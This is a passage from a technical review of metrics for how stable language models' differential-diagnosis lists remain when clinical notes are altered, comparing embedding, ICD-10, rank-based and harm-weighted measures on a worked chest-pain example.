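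The pronouns may not have caused the differences in these examples. In each of the three pairs, one explanation relies on a finding that is absent from the other. For the child, one explanation includes the X-ray result, while in the other the model writes that the X-ray was not shown. Some pairs may therefore have compared versions of a case with different findings removed. The study also includes no repeated runs on identical wording, so ordinary run-to-run variation could explain some of the lowest scores.

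The term "embedding stability" is also used for a different method, which embeds the case notes instead of the model's answer. *Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) presents one such method, called LAPD. Vijayaraj edited notes by hiding clinical terms, negating them, replacing them with synonyms or changing the numbers by 5% to 15%, and had five language models diagnose each version. How far an edit moved a note's embedding was only weakly correlated with whether the diagnosis changed, so a small shift in the input's embedding does not guarantee a small change in the output. Many of the edits altered the clinical facts, so some of the changed diagnoses may have been correct.

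LAPD's main measure, the latent diagnosis flip rate, is easy to misread. Vijayaraj trained a simple classifier to predict the diagnosis from the note's embedding, and defined the flip rate as the share of notes for which the classifier's prediction changes after an edit. The rate should therefore be 0 when there is no edit, but the paper's table gives 0.91. The figure falls as the edits grow, to 0.35 when all the clinical terms are hidden and to 0.73 when all are replaced with synonyms. On 90 real hospital notes, it falls from 0.69 with no edit to 0.42 with every term hidden.

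The figures in the table are almost certainly rates of agreement, since a flip rate could hardly behave like this. The paper's conclusion also treats them as agreement, taking the fall to mean that the classifier no longer follows the language model's diagnosis. However, another passage treats values above 0.5 as a sign of fragility, which would be right only for a flip rate. Quoting the figures as flip rates would reverse the result.

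### Matching diagnoses one by one

Comparing individual diagnoses avoids the dilution that comes from averaging. Liu and colleagues did this to compare models' lists with the lists in published reports of rare skin diseases:

1. A language model extracts the names from both lists.
2. An embedding model trained on more than a million skin images with captions turns each name into a vector.
3. The program computes the cosine for every pair of names across the two lists and rescales it, so that 0.6 becomes 0 and 1.0 stays at 1.
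4. It discards pairs below a threshold, which should leave synonyms such as ringworm and tinea corporis but not psoriasis and eczema.
5. It matches the remaining names one to one and calculates measures such as Jaccard similarity from the matches.

The one-to-one rule matters because a list could otherwise earn credit several times over by naming five variants of a heart attack. The threshold makes this method a synonym matcher in the end, since a pair either counts or doesn't. Dropping the threshold and adding up the similarities gives a soft overlap:

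soft overlap = (sum of the similarities of the matched pairs) / k

where the program chooses the matching with the largest sum. Liu and colleagues use a greedy shortcut that builds the matching pair by pair, and such shortcuts can miss the best total. Suppose that diagnosis a has a similarity of 0.9 with x and 0.8 with y, while b has 0.8 with x and 0.1 with y. Taking the closest pair first gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but matching a with y and b with x gives 1.6. With lists of five there are only 120 possible matchings, so a program can simply try them all.

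In the chest-pain example, suppose the similarity is 0.8 for costochondritis and muscle strain, 0.8 for acute coronary syndrome and stable angina, and 0 for every other pair of different diagnoses (these numbers are invented). The four shared diagnoses contribute 4 to the sum, so list B has a soft overlap of 4.8/5, or 0.96. List C scores 0.80, because panic attack has no similarity to the aortic dissection it replaces. A harmless substitution now counts as a much smaller change than the loss of dissection, as advocates of comparing by meaning hope. But list D also scores 0.96, because acute coronary syndrome and stable angina have the same 0.8 similarity.

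Whether real embedding models would supply such numbers is doubtful. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests five configurations of biomedical embedding models on 17 pairs of diagnosis names. It uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so lower means more alike. For two of the pairs the distances are:

| Pair | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension and high blood pressure | 0.062 | 0.346 |
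| Acute kidney injury and chronic kidney disease | 0.261 | 0.526 |

Each configuration places the synonyms closer together than the two kidney conditions. But over the whole set, none of the five cleanly separates everyday synonyms from related but different diseases. The table also shows why a threshold chosen for one model can't be reused for another. A cut-off of 0.3 would reject "high blood pressure" as a name for hypertension in one configuration and accept acute kidney injury as chronic kidney disease in another.

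Dermatologists' judgements moderately support Liu and colleagues' measure. Three dermatologists rated how similar the predicted and reference diagnoses were in 50 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the embedding score. The paper calls this correlation strong, which overstates it. When the dermatologists chose the more similar of two pairs, the score agreed with them 78% of the time. BERTScore, a general-purpose measure that matches the words of two texts by embedding, did no better than chance on either task, so a specialised model clearly helps.

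Diagnoses can be similar in more than one sense. *KEEP* (2025) scores embedding models on two kinds of similarity, based on a medical classification and on how often conditions occur in the same patients. BioClinBERT, a language model trained on clinical text, scores 0.40 on the first and 0.13 on the second. Cui2Vec scores slightly lower on the first, at 0.37, but much higher on the second, at 0.55. Diabetes and diabetic eye disease often occur together, but replacing one with the other on a list gives a doctor quite different advice. A researcher who picks a model for its high similarity scores may therefore measure the wrong kind of similarity.

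### Distance in a disease classification

A published classification offers similarities that anyone can look up. The usual choice is ICD-10, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, which forms a tree. Each chapter, such as diseases of the circulatory system, contains sections, which contain categories and then subcategories. *xMICD* (2026) describes two established measures that use the positions of two codes in the tree. One of them, Wu–Palmer similarity, is

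similarity = 2 × depth of the lowest shared ancestor / (depth of code 1 + depth of code 2)

If a chapter has depth 1 and a subcategory depth 4, two subcategories in the same section have a similarity of 2 × 2 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. Two in different chapters have a similarity of 0. These values can replace cosines in a soft overlap.

H-DDx applies the tree to whole lists. It adds every ancestor of every diagnosis to the list, all the way up to the chapter, and then compares the enlarged sets. For one pair of lists,

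hierarchical F1 = 2 × number of shared codes / (codes in set 1 + codes in set 2)

Lim and colleagues calculate precision (the number of shared codes divided by the size of the predicted set) and recall (the number of shared codes divided by the size of the reference set), average each over many cases, and then combine the two averages. They measure accuracy by comparing a model's list with a reference list, but the same formula can compare the lists a model gives before and after an input change.

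The original chest-pain list expands to 18 codes: three chapters and five codes at each lower level. List D shares 16 of them, for a score of 0.89, because acute coronary syndrome and stable angina belong to the same section, ischaemic heart diseases. List C expands to 19 codes and shares 15 with the original, for a score of 0.81. It loses dissection but keeps the circulatory chapter, which also contains acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism. List B scores lowest, at 0.78. ICD-10 files costochondritis under musculoskeletal diseases but a recent muscle strain under injuries, so the most harmless of the three substitutions changes chapter. Coding the strain as a musculoskeletal disease would raise B's score to 0.83, above C's.

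The classification exists to produce consistent statistics, and its branches follow body systems and causes. It doesn't reflect the emergency doctor's grouping, which puts both conditions under chest wall pain.

When Lim and colleagues ranked the 22 models by this score instead of by top-5 accuracy, MediPhi, a small model trained on medical text, rose from 20th to second. They conclude that ordinary accuracy undervalues specialised models, whose answers are often in the right area without being exact. This fits their broader finding that models scored about 60% at the chapter level but only 10% to 20% at the subcategory level. However, the large change in rank reflects small differences in score, since MediPhi scored 0.353 and the model in 13th place scored 0.329.

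In Lim and colleagues' leading example, a 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis has bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. GPT-4o lists bronchiectasis first and MediPhi doesn't list it at all, yet MediPhi scores higher, at 0.57 to GPT-4o's 0.21. Lim and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MediPhi's list is more coherent, and they point out that pneumonia and bronchitis are in the same chapter as the correct diagnosis.

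The reference list contains five conditions, including bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, and MediPhi names all three. These three account for all eight of its shared codes. Pneumonia adds none, because bronchitis has already supplied the respiratory chapter, and deleting pneumonia from MediPhi's list would raise the score to 0.62. So MediPhi scores higher mainly because it names other diagnoses on the reference list, while pneumonia, the near miss that the measure should reward, lowers its score. When the measure is used for stability, a list can therefore lose the correct diagnosis and still score well if it keeps enough of its other branches.

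Before lists can be compared this way, a program must turn the free-text diagnoses into codes. H-DDx uses an embedding model to find 15 candidate codes and GPT-4o to choose one. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, the embedding model's first choice was right 71% of the time, and GPT-4o's choice was right 93% of the time. Three of the seven rows in the paper's error table, two of them duplicates, fall outside the correct category. The worst error puts transient fatigue under the effects of heat, in another chapter. These rows contradict Lim and colleagues' statement that all the errors were still correct one level up in the tree and so hardly affect the scores. Errors this rare would change an average very little, but they could determine the score of a single pair of lists.

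### Bringing rank back in

Soft overlap and hierarchical F1 both ignore order. Moving aortic dissection from last place to first would leave either at 1.

*Computing Similarity Distances Between Rankings* (Farnoud, Su and colleagues, 2014) combines order with similarity by giving each swap of two items a weight, which is smaller when the items are similar. The distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one into the other. In the paper's example, a ranking of American politicians changes less when two Democrats trade places than when a Democrat and a Republican do, because the order of the parties stays the same. The weight of a swap is the total length of the branches between the two items in a tree, so a disease classification could supply the weights directly. Finding the series with the smallest total weight is hard for long rankings and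 most trees, but six diagnoses have only 720 possible orders, which is few enough to search in full.

If the diagnosis missing from each chest-pain list is again placed sixth, each altered list differs from the original by one swap. If the distance for a swap is 1 minus the invented similarity between the two diagnoses, it is 0.2 for B, 1 for C and 0.2 for D. B and D have the same distance, even though the swap involves the fourth rank in B and the first in D, because the distance depends on which diagnoses are swapped and not on their ranks.

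The earlier paper *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri, 2012) also takes position into account. In its example, a ranking of the world's most liveable cities, swapping Melbourne and Vienna at the top changes the winner and involves two continents, while swapping Toronto and Calgary lower down does neither. Ordinary Kendall distance is 1 in both cases. The paper weights swaps so that those near the top, or between dissimilar items, add more to the distance.

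For short diagnosis lists, a soft version of average overlap is a simpler way to get both effects. Average overlap counts the diagnoses that two lists share at each depth, and the soft version replaces that count with the summed similarity of the best one-to-one matching. For list D, this raises the agreement at the first depth from 0 to 0.8 and the average over all five depths from 0.54 to 0.91.

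| Measure | List B | List C | List D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Similarities (1 = identical)* | | | |
| Top-5 overlap after merging synonyms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cosine between averaged vectors* | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| Soft overlap* | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Hierarchical F1 on ICD-10 codes | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Soft average overlap* | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| *Distance (0 = identical)* | | | |
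| Cheapest swaps* | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

\* These rows use the invented similarities. For the cosines, a similarity of 0 means a raw cosine of 0.6, as in Liu and colleagues' rescaling.

Soft average overlap is the only one of these measures that ranks B alone as the smallest change, as most clinicians probably would. Its order for C and D depends on the invented similarity values. If the similarity between acute coronary syndrome and stable angina were above about 0.91, D would count as a smaller change than C. Losing dissection lowers the score by only 0.04 because dissection was in last place.

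List D is the harder case for every measure based on meaning. By soft overlap it is 96% unchanged, and on the ICD-10 tree it is the most stable of the three. These scores are reasonable because the two conditions share a mechanism and both can cause chest pressure. But a patient with acute coronary syndrome needs emergency care, while one with stable angina can often wait for an outpatient appointment. A doctor who trusted list D could send home a patient who needs emergency care.

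The kidney pair in *The Patient Is Always Right?* also combines an acute condition that may need treatment within hours with a chronic one that develops over months or years. A better embedding model would not necessarily give such pairs a lower similarity score, because the two conditions are close in anatomy, mechanism and vocabulary. A researcher could ask cardiologists to lower the score for acute coronary syndrome and stable angina by hand, but the score would then reflect how urgently the patient needs treatment, which is a judgement about harm.

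## Giving dangerous diagnoses more weight

Harm-weighted measures count losing or demoting a dangerous diagnosis more heavily than losing or demoting a benign one. If a doctor never considers aortic dissection, a patient who has it may die the same day, whereas a patient with overlooked costochondritis will probably have a sore chest for a few weeks.

The argument for giving dangerous diagnoses more weight is that some diagnostic errors do more harm than others, and a hospital testing a model wants to know about that harm. A doctor could accept a model that always swaps one chest-wall complaint for another when the notes are reworded, but not one that always drops a life-threatening condition, yet both models could have an average overlap of 0.80.

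A score with no explicit weights still weights every diagnosis equally. Anyone who relies on top-5 overlap, for example, assumes that losing dissection from the list is as serious as losing costochondritis. Few doctors would agree, since some diagnoses are listed only because missing them could cause serious harm.

An unweighted score can also change little when a model's handling of severe diseases changes a lot. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents CaRDI, a program that questions a simulated patient, then gives a leading diagnosis and a set of alternatives to keep in mind. The researchers tested it on 490 cases from DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic patient records. When they removed the component that tracks plausible alternatives, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell only from 96.4% to 95.4%, but the omission rate for severe diseases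 rose from 30% to 49%. Another method named the right disease first in 87% of cases but scored only 0.08 for ruling severe diseases in and out correctly. A model that asked no questions scored 0.25 on the same measure, although its leading diagnosis was right in only a third of cases.

### Building a score

A harm-weighted stability score takes four decisions:

1. Choose the diagnoses that are both dangerous to miss and plausible for this patient.
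2. Give every diagnosis a weight.
3. Decide how much a diagnosis's rank should matter.
4. Score losses and additions separately.

Clinicians should make the choice in step 1 before they see any of the model's lists. Otherwise they may unintentionally call a diagnosis implausible because the model dropped it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends a scoring key for each case that names the dangerous conditions the illness could be mistaken for. It also recommends that raters judge a list by the evidence available when the model wrote it, not by the diagnosis that doctors confirmed later. The same rule suits a stability test, because dissection was still worth considering even if the patient turned out to have reflux.

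The simplest score needs only step 1:

cannot-miss drop rate = (cannot-miss diagnoses that the altered list has lost) / (cannot-miss diagnoses on the original list)

The original chest-pain list has three dangerous diagnoses: acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection. List B keeps all of them, so its drop rate is 0. Lists C and D each lose one, for a rate of 0.33. Over many cases, a researcher can add up the lost diagnoses and divide by the total number of dangerous diagnoses in the original lists. Reporting the share of cases with at least one loss is also useful, since a single loss may be enough to harm the patient.

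Adding weights gives a score for the whole list:

weighted retention = (total weight of the diagnoses on both lists) / (total weight of the original list)

Suppose the three dangerous conditions each have a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 1. These weights are invented for illustration and have not been clinically validated. The original list then has a total weight of 17. List B loses costochondritis and keeps 16/17 of that weight, or 0.94. Lists C and D each lose a diagnosis with a weight of 5 and keep 12/17, or 0.71.

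Weighted retention ignores rank, so it can't tell the loss of the top diagnosis from the loss of the last. A discount d(r) makes lower ranks count for less. Researchers who evaluate search engines often use d(r) = 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for the first rank and falls to 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 over the next four. A diagnosis that has left the list has a discount of 0. With r₁ and r₂ as the old and new ranks,

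rank-discounted loss = Σ w(x) × max(0, d(r₁) − d(r₂)) / Σ w(x) × d(r₁)

where both sums run over the diagnoses on the original list. The denominator for the chest-pain list is 10.5. List B loses 0.43 of that, list C loses 5 × 0.39 and list D loses 5 × 1, so the scores are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.48. This formula also picks up demotions. If dissection and acute coronary syndrome traded places, top-5 overlap would stay at 1, but the rank-discounted loss would be 0.29, because acute coronary syndrome would have dropped to the last line.

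With the discount, moving acute coronary syndrome from first to second place produces a loss of 0.18, about the same as deleting dissection from fifth place. This is questionable because a doctor who reads all five lines would hardly notice the demotion but could not know about the deletion. Weighted retention suits that reader better, while the discount suits a reader who may stop after the first line or two.

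The score for list D also depends on how strictly the researcher matches names. If stable angina counts as a form of the same disease, as the row for heart attacks and angina in the MSD table might suggest, list D has lost nothing and its score falls from 0.48 to 0. Strict matching is safer for dangerous diagnoses because a looser rule can hide the loss that the score is meant to detect.

### Additions and direction

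A change to the notes can also add diagnoses. In the earlier example, a collapsed lung enters at the top, the other four diagnoses move down, and dissection drops off the list. The rank-discounted loss is 0.41, even though the new entry is an emergency that the doctor may want to see.

It would be a mistake to subtract the new diagnosis from the loss. A patient with a dissection gains nothing when the model puts a collapsed lung in its place. The two kinds of change also have different costs. Losing a dangerous diagnosis risks a missed disease, while adding one risks an unnecessary test. In Mandell's formula for the treatment threshold, these are the benefit B forgone and the harm R incurred. A separate score for additions could therefore be

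addition cost = Σ c(x), over the diagnoses that only the altered list contains

where c(x) is the cost of investigating x in a patient who doesn't have it. A collapsed lung might have a low cost, because many patients with chest pain have an X-ray anyway. Dissection would have a higher one, because looking for it usually means a CT scan with injected contrast.

Unlike overlap or Jaccard similarity, weighted retention depends on which list comes first. It is 0.71 going from the original list to list C, but 12/13, or 0.92, going from list C to the original, because the only loss is panic attack. This asymmetry is reasonable when one version of the notes is real and the other is a deliberate alteration. When neither is the original, as with the male and female versions of a case that Tsintsiper and colleagues compared, a researcher should score both directions. In their example, the man's list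 had pulmonary embolism where the woman's had panic attack, and scoring only from the woman's list to the man's could make that difference look harmless.

### Putting weights into rank distances

Weights can also go into the Kendall and footrule distances. Chen and Jagadish attach them to ranks. Dasdan (2018), in *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity*, attaches them to the items, so a diagnosis keeps its weight wherever it appears:

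element-weighted Kendall distance = Σ [w(x) + w(y)] / 2, over all pairs x, y whose order differs

element-weighted footrule distance = Σ w(x) × |rank on list 1 − rank on list 2|

Dasdan first adds each list's missing items to its end, in the order they have on the other list. In the chest-pain example, this puts each list's missing diagnosis sixth. The Kendall distances are then 7 for B, 3 for C and 27 for D. Even with weights of 5, losing dissection counts as a smaller change than swapping two harmless chest-wall complaints.

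Larger weights would not help. In list B, costochondritis falls below dissection, and muscle strain enters above dissection. Dissection stays in fifth place but belongs to two of the three pairs that change order. In list C, only dissection and panic attack change order. If dissection has weight w, the distance is w + 2 for B and (w + 1)/2 for C, so B's distance is always more than twice C's.

The footrule does better because it counts only the diagnoses that move. It scores B at 4, C at 6 and D at 30, and it scores C higher than B whenever dissection's weight is more than 3.

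This contradicts part of Dasdan's main result, which is that the weighted Kendall distance is never more than the weighted footrule distance and never less than half of it. Dasdan concludes that the footrule, which is simpler to calculate, can substitute for the Kendall distance. But List B has a Kendall distance of 7 and a footrule distance of 4. The upper limit on the Kendall distance holds when all weights are equal, but it can fail when lighter items cross a heavy one that stays in place. Researchers who give dangerous diagnoses more weight therefore can't treat the two distances as interchangeable.

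| Measure | List B | List C | List D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Retention (1 = nothing lost)* | | | |
| Weighted retention | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| *Losses and distances (0 = no change)* | | | |
| Cannot-miss drop rate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rank-discounted loss | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Element-weighted Kendall distance, normalised | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Element-weighted footrule distance, normalised | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

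The last two rows divide each distance by its value for a completely reversed list. Weighted retention in the first row and all the rows from the third onward use the weights of 5 and 1.

### Related measures in the literature

Researchers already weight diagnoses by severity when they measure accuracy. Zhou and colleagues calculate the share of a reference list that a model has omitted:

omission = Σ κ(y) × g(y), over the omitted diagnoses / Σ κ(y) × g(y), over all diagnoses

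Here κ(y) is a severity weight of at least 1, and g(y) is the weight of diagnosis y in the reference list, where more plausible diagnoses have higher weights. An unlikely but severe disease can then count as much as a likely but mild one. Most language models' lists contain no probabilities, so a stability score has to use rank as a rough substitute for g(y).

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 models in simulated online consultations using a severity-weighted, rank-discounted recall. This measure divides the credit a list earns by the credit for an ideal ordering, which is close in form to the rank-discounted loss. It also compares a model's list with the correct diagnoses rather than with another list from the same model.

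Work on stability has used weights unrelated to harm, or none. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) defines stability as accuracy weighted by how much the input text changed, so a correct answer counts for more when the question was more heavily altered, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* measures how often rewording changes the model's prediction and whether it ever changes a correct answer to a wrong one, without weighting either by harm.

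A search of one preprint archive found no validated measure that combines harm weights with a comparison of lists before and after an input change. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a medical journal could have published one. The formulas above are best treated as a way to build such a measure. Validating it would require at least checking that its scores agree with clinicians' judgements of which changes are dangerous.

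### Where the weights could come from

Clinicians could rate how dangerous it would be to miss each diagnosis, but experience with safety ratings suggests that they would often disagree. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had panels of two specialists score models' diagnoses for patients at a South African hospital, including a score from 1 to 5 for the risk of harm if doctors followed the model instead of the panel. When a separate panel scored 30 of the diagnoses again, the rank correlation between the two sets of safety scores was only 0.29, compared with 0.40 for diagnostic accuracy. The second panel had the reference diagnosis and reasoning but not the case, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, ratings this variable give little support for giving one diagnosis a weight of 5 and another a weight of 4. Raters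 would have fewer distinctions to make if they only sorted diagnoses into "dangerous" and "not dangerous".

Qiao and colleagues used 35,792 real online consultations to find which diseases commonly occur with each symptom, then drew on guidelines and a clinician review to raise the importance of rare or life-threatening ones. The final weight combines a frequency score with a severity weight. The result suits a benchmark that rewards models for ranking common diagnoses highly, but works poorly as a harm weight because a mild illness can gain weight just by being common.

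A published severity scale would save each team from inventing its own. DDXPlus assigns a severity level to every disease in it, so teams that use the dataset can apply the same weights. Lower numbers mean more severe diseases, so researchers have to reverse the scale before using it for weighting. The levels rank diseases by severity but don't show how much more harm it does to miss a disease at one level than at the next. Each disease also has the same level for every patient, although pneumonia is usually more dangerous for a ninety-year-old than for a student.

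Estimates of actual harm would provide ratios between the weights. David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, and his colleagues have estimated how many Americans die or suffer permanent disability each year because of diagnostic errors. For each dangerous disease, they combine the number of new cases with how often doctors miss it and how often a miss causes serious harm. The useful figure for a stability score is the harm per missed case, which is the probability of death or disability when a doctor overlooks the disease. The national totals would be the wrong weights because a disease can reach a high total by being common. The harm per missed case still describes past errors by doctors, who may have caught some of the missed diseases a day later, and the delay after a model's omission could be longer or shorter.

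### Six time-critical diagnoses

A researcher can also score a short list of emergencies separately instead of using graded weights. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *EarlyDx*, using records of emergency patients admitted to one American hospital. Models listed diagnoses based on what was on record at admission, and the team compared these with the diagnoses the emergency department had recorded. For the main ranking, they counted only diagnoses that the early record clearly supported.

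The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of listed diagnoses that are correct) with recall (the share of correct diagnoses that the model lists). The best system by this score was Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that the team had trained on records of other patients at the same hospital. It scored 0.51, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.5, 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.31 for a clinician working from the same records.

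The team then scored the same answers on six conditions: heart attack, sepsis, bleeding inside the skull, pulmonary embolism, stroke and gastrointestinal bleeding. The trained model missed nearly half of the recorded cases of these conditions. The last two columns of the table below convert the published recall and precision into misses and false alerts per 100 recorded cases.

| | F1, all supported diagnoses | Recall, six conditions | Precision, six conditions | Missed per 100 | False alerts per 100 |
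|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3.5-4B | 0.51 | 54% | 78% | 46 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.40 | 75% | 25–28% | 25 | 193–225 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.28 | 85% | 25–28% | 15 | 219–255 |
| Clinician | 0.31 | 78% | 44% | 22 | 99 |

Claude raised an alert for at least one of the six conditions in 46 of 200 randomly chosen encounters, although only 14 had one on record. Of the general-purpose models Li and colleagues name, only Claude matched or exceeded the clinician's recall, although they describe the general-purpose models as a group as doing so. GPT-5.5 missed more cases than the clinician and raised about twice as many false alerts.

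Which of these is best depends on how many false alerts a missed emergency is worth. If a miss is as bad as W false alerts, the total cost per 100 cases is

cost = W × missed cases + false alerts

The trained model has the lowest cost when W is below about 3.5. Above that, the clinician has the lowest cost until W reaches somewhere between 17 and 22, after which Claude does. Between the two models, the trained one has the lower cost until W reaches about 7. Ranking by F1 doesn't show that the best choice depends on W.

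Some of the false alerts may not have been mistakes. The reference contains only the hospital's final billing diagnoses, so if a doctor reasonably suspected a pulmonary embolism and a scan ruled it out, the suspicion would count as a false alert. Li and colleagues also scored the clinician and two of the general-purpose models on samples of the test cases, and describe the comparison as indicative.

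Most of the conditions the trained model missed were ones the record didn't yet confirm. When the team counted only emergencies that the early record clearly supported, the model's recall rose to 85%, the highest of any system. The model had learned from records of confirmed diagnoses, so it wasn't trained to list dangers that were still only suspected, as cannot-miss diagnoses often are when a doctor first writes the list.

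*EarlyDx* measures accuracy, but a stability study could use its six conditions and count how often each one drops out of the ranked list when the notes change. The choice of conditions would matter as much as any weight given to them. Aortic dissection isn't one of the six, so list C would have a drop rate of 0.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

A weight of 5 for aortic dissection is no more justified than a weight of 4 or 20. If the results depend on that number, a developer could choose whichever value favours its own model.

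The usual reply is to vary the weights and check whether the conclusion still holds. Chen and Jagadish apply this check to published rankings, such as those of universities. An older measure gives the fraction of all possible weightings that produce exactly the same ranking. Chen and Jagadish also give credit to weightings that produce a nearly identical ranking, because swapping two almost tied entries near the bottom seldom matters.

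The chest-pain example is simple enough to check in full. Let the three dangerous conditions share a weight w, with all others at 1. Weighted retention scores B as the smallest change whenever w is more than 1. For the rank-discounted loss, w must be more than d(4)/d(5), which is about 1.11. A steeper discount needs a larger weight: 1.25 if the discount is 1/r, and 2 if it halves at each rank. The scores themselves don't change much either:

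| Weight of dangerous conditions | Loss, list B | Loss, list C | Loss, list D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The order of C and D is less secure. If dissection had more than about 2.6 times the weight of acute coronary syndrome, losing dissection from fifth place would score worse than losing acute coronary syndrome from first. Someone who believes doctors will think of a heart attack even without the model might well choose such weights. The weights would at least make this medical disagreement visible.

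On real data, the effect of the weights can be larger. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a collection of medical reasoning with deliberate errors, scores the severity of each error by combining three components with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Its developers varied the weights on 3,000 errors. Changing the weight for how far an error disrupts later steps by 0.1 moved the severity score by more than 0.05 in over 40% of cases. Changing the weight for the type of error by the same amount never moved the score that far. The labels "critical", "major", "moderate" and "minor" didn't change, because a separate rule assigns them without using the weights. The cannot-miss drop rate has the same advantage, because it depends on which diagnoses clinicians call dangerous but not on how much more dangerous those diagnoses are than others.

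### Long and alarming lists

Weighting by harm may also encourage models to name every emergency they can. Claude had the highest recall of any model in *EarlyDx*, and it also wrote the longest lists of the leading models, averaging 5.78 diagnoses against 1.43 in the reference. Some of its high recall came from the length of its lists. When Li and colleagues showed it five examples of shorter answers, the average fell to 2.76 diagnoses, and its recall for all supported diagnoses fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

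Asking for exactly five diagnoses removes the advantage of a longer list, but a model could still list five emergencies. Penalizing additions, as suggested above, discourages a model from adding an emergency each time the notes mention a new, irrelevant detail, but not from giving every patient with chest pain the same five emergencies. Such a list never loses or gains a diagnosis, so it scores perfectly on retention and additions, yet doctors who relied on it would order unnecessary scans for patients with heartburn. Only a comparison with the patients' actual diagnoses, like the count of false alerts in *EarlyDx*, would reveal this problem.

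### Keeping dangerous losses out of the average

An average can hide a poor safety rating even when safety is heavily weighted. Bassett and colleagues give patient safety 30% of their four-part score, so a diagnosis with the worst safety rating, 1 out of 5, and top marks for everything else would still score 3.8. They avoid this problem by also reporting how often the safety rating is 2 or lower. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds up seven weighted ratings of a simulated consultation. Only one covers the differential diagnosis, so good history-taking can make up for a poor list.

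A cap on the total score has a similar effect. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary clinic where language models assess patients before surgery. One model acts as the anaesthetist, others as specialists, and a judge compares their lists of risks. Critical risks make up 30% of the score, and a single major omission limits the score for that part to 0.40. If everything else were perfect, the total would still be 82 out of 100 (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40), which counts as medium agreement. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap the total at 69 after such an omission and send the case to a human reviewer.

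They also point out that the cap fails if the anaesthetist and the specialist miss the same risk. Their example is a patient who once had bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs permanently vulnerable to the high oxygen levels used in anaesthesia. A stability score has the same problem, since it doesn't count a diagnosis missing from both lists as lost. Detecting the omission requires a reference set of dangerous diagnoses that doesn't come from the model.

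Jiang and colleagues go further by keeping safety-critical errors separate from the total score. Missing a dangerous condition despite evidence for it gets the lowest of five scores for the differential diagnosis. Breaching a safety requirement listed in the key in advance also raises a separate flag, which good scores elsewhere can't cancel. They have not yet tested whether different raters would apply the rubric consistently.

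For stability, the equivalent of the flag is a count of the cases in which a cannot-miss diagnosis disappeared, reported alongside any weighted average. A strict version could adapt the worst-case measure in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* and fail a case if any rewording removes a dangerous diagnosis. The failure rate would depend heavily on the number of rewordings. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of removing dissection, 5% of cases would fail with one rewording and about 40% would fail with ten. A model that samples its words at random might also drop dissection in 5% of runs on unchanged notes.

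## Separating the effect of the input from run-to-run variation

A model may drop aortic dissection from its list when it is run a second time on the same notes. If a researcher compares only one list from the original notes with one from a reworded version, they can't tell whether the rewording caused such an omission, whatever similarity measure they use.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, object to comparing a single answer from before an input change with a single answer from after it, because the two could differ through random variation alone. Although the patient loses a diagnosis either way, the cause matters for the remedy, because combining several runs reduces random variation but does little for a model that reacts to the wording. The cause also matters for claims of bias. If women's lists differ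 from men's no more than men's lists differ from one another, there is no evidence that the patient's sex changed anything, which is why the lack of a same-sex baseline in Tsintsiper and colleagues' study is a problem.

### How much lists vary when the input stays the same

Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, entered the same 104 difficult hospital cases twice into three chatbots and asked for five diagnoses each time. On average, the two lists shared 2.3 diagnoses for Bard and 2.4 for both Claude 2 and GPT-4, a top-5 overlap of less than 0.5. Coding the diagnoses in ICD-10 should have kept most synonyms from counting as changes. Had the cases been reworded before the second run, the same overlap would have made the models look extremely sensitive to wording.

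Those chatbots are long out of date. In the closest recent counterpart, *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) had four openly available models list up to seven diagnoses for each of 302 published cases, 20 times per setting. They measured how many of the reference diagnoses appear in at least one run, not how much the runs overlap.

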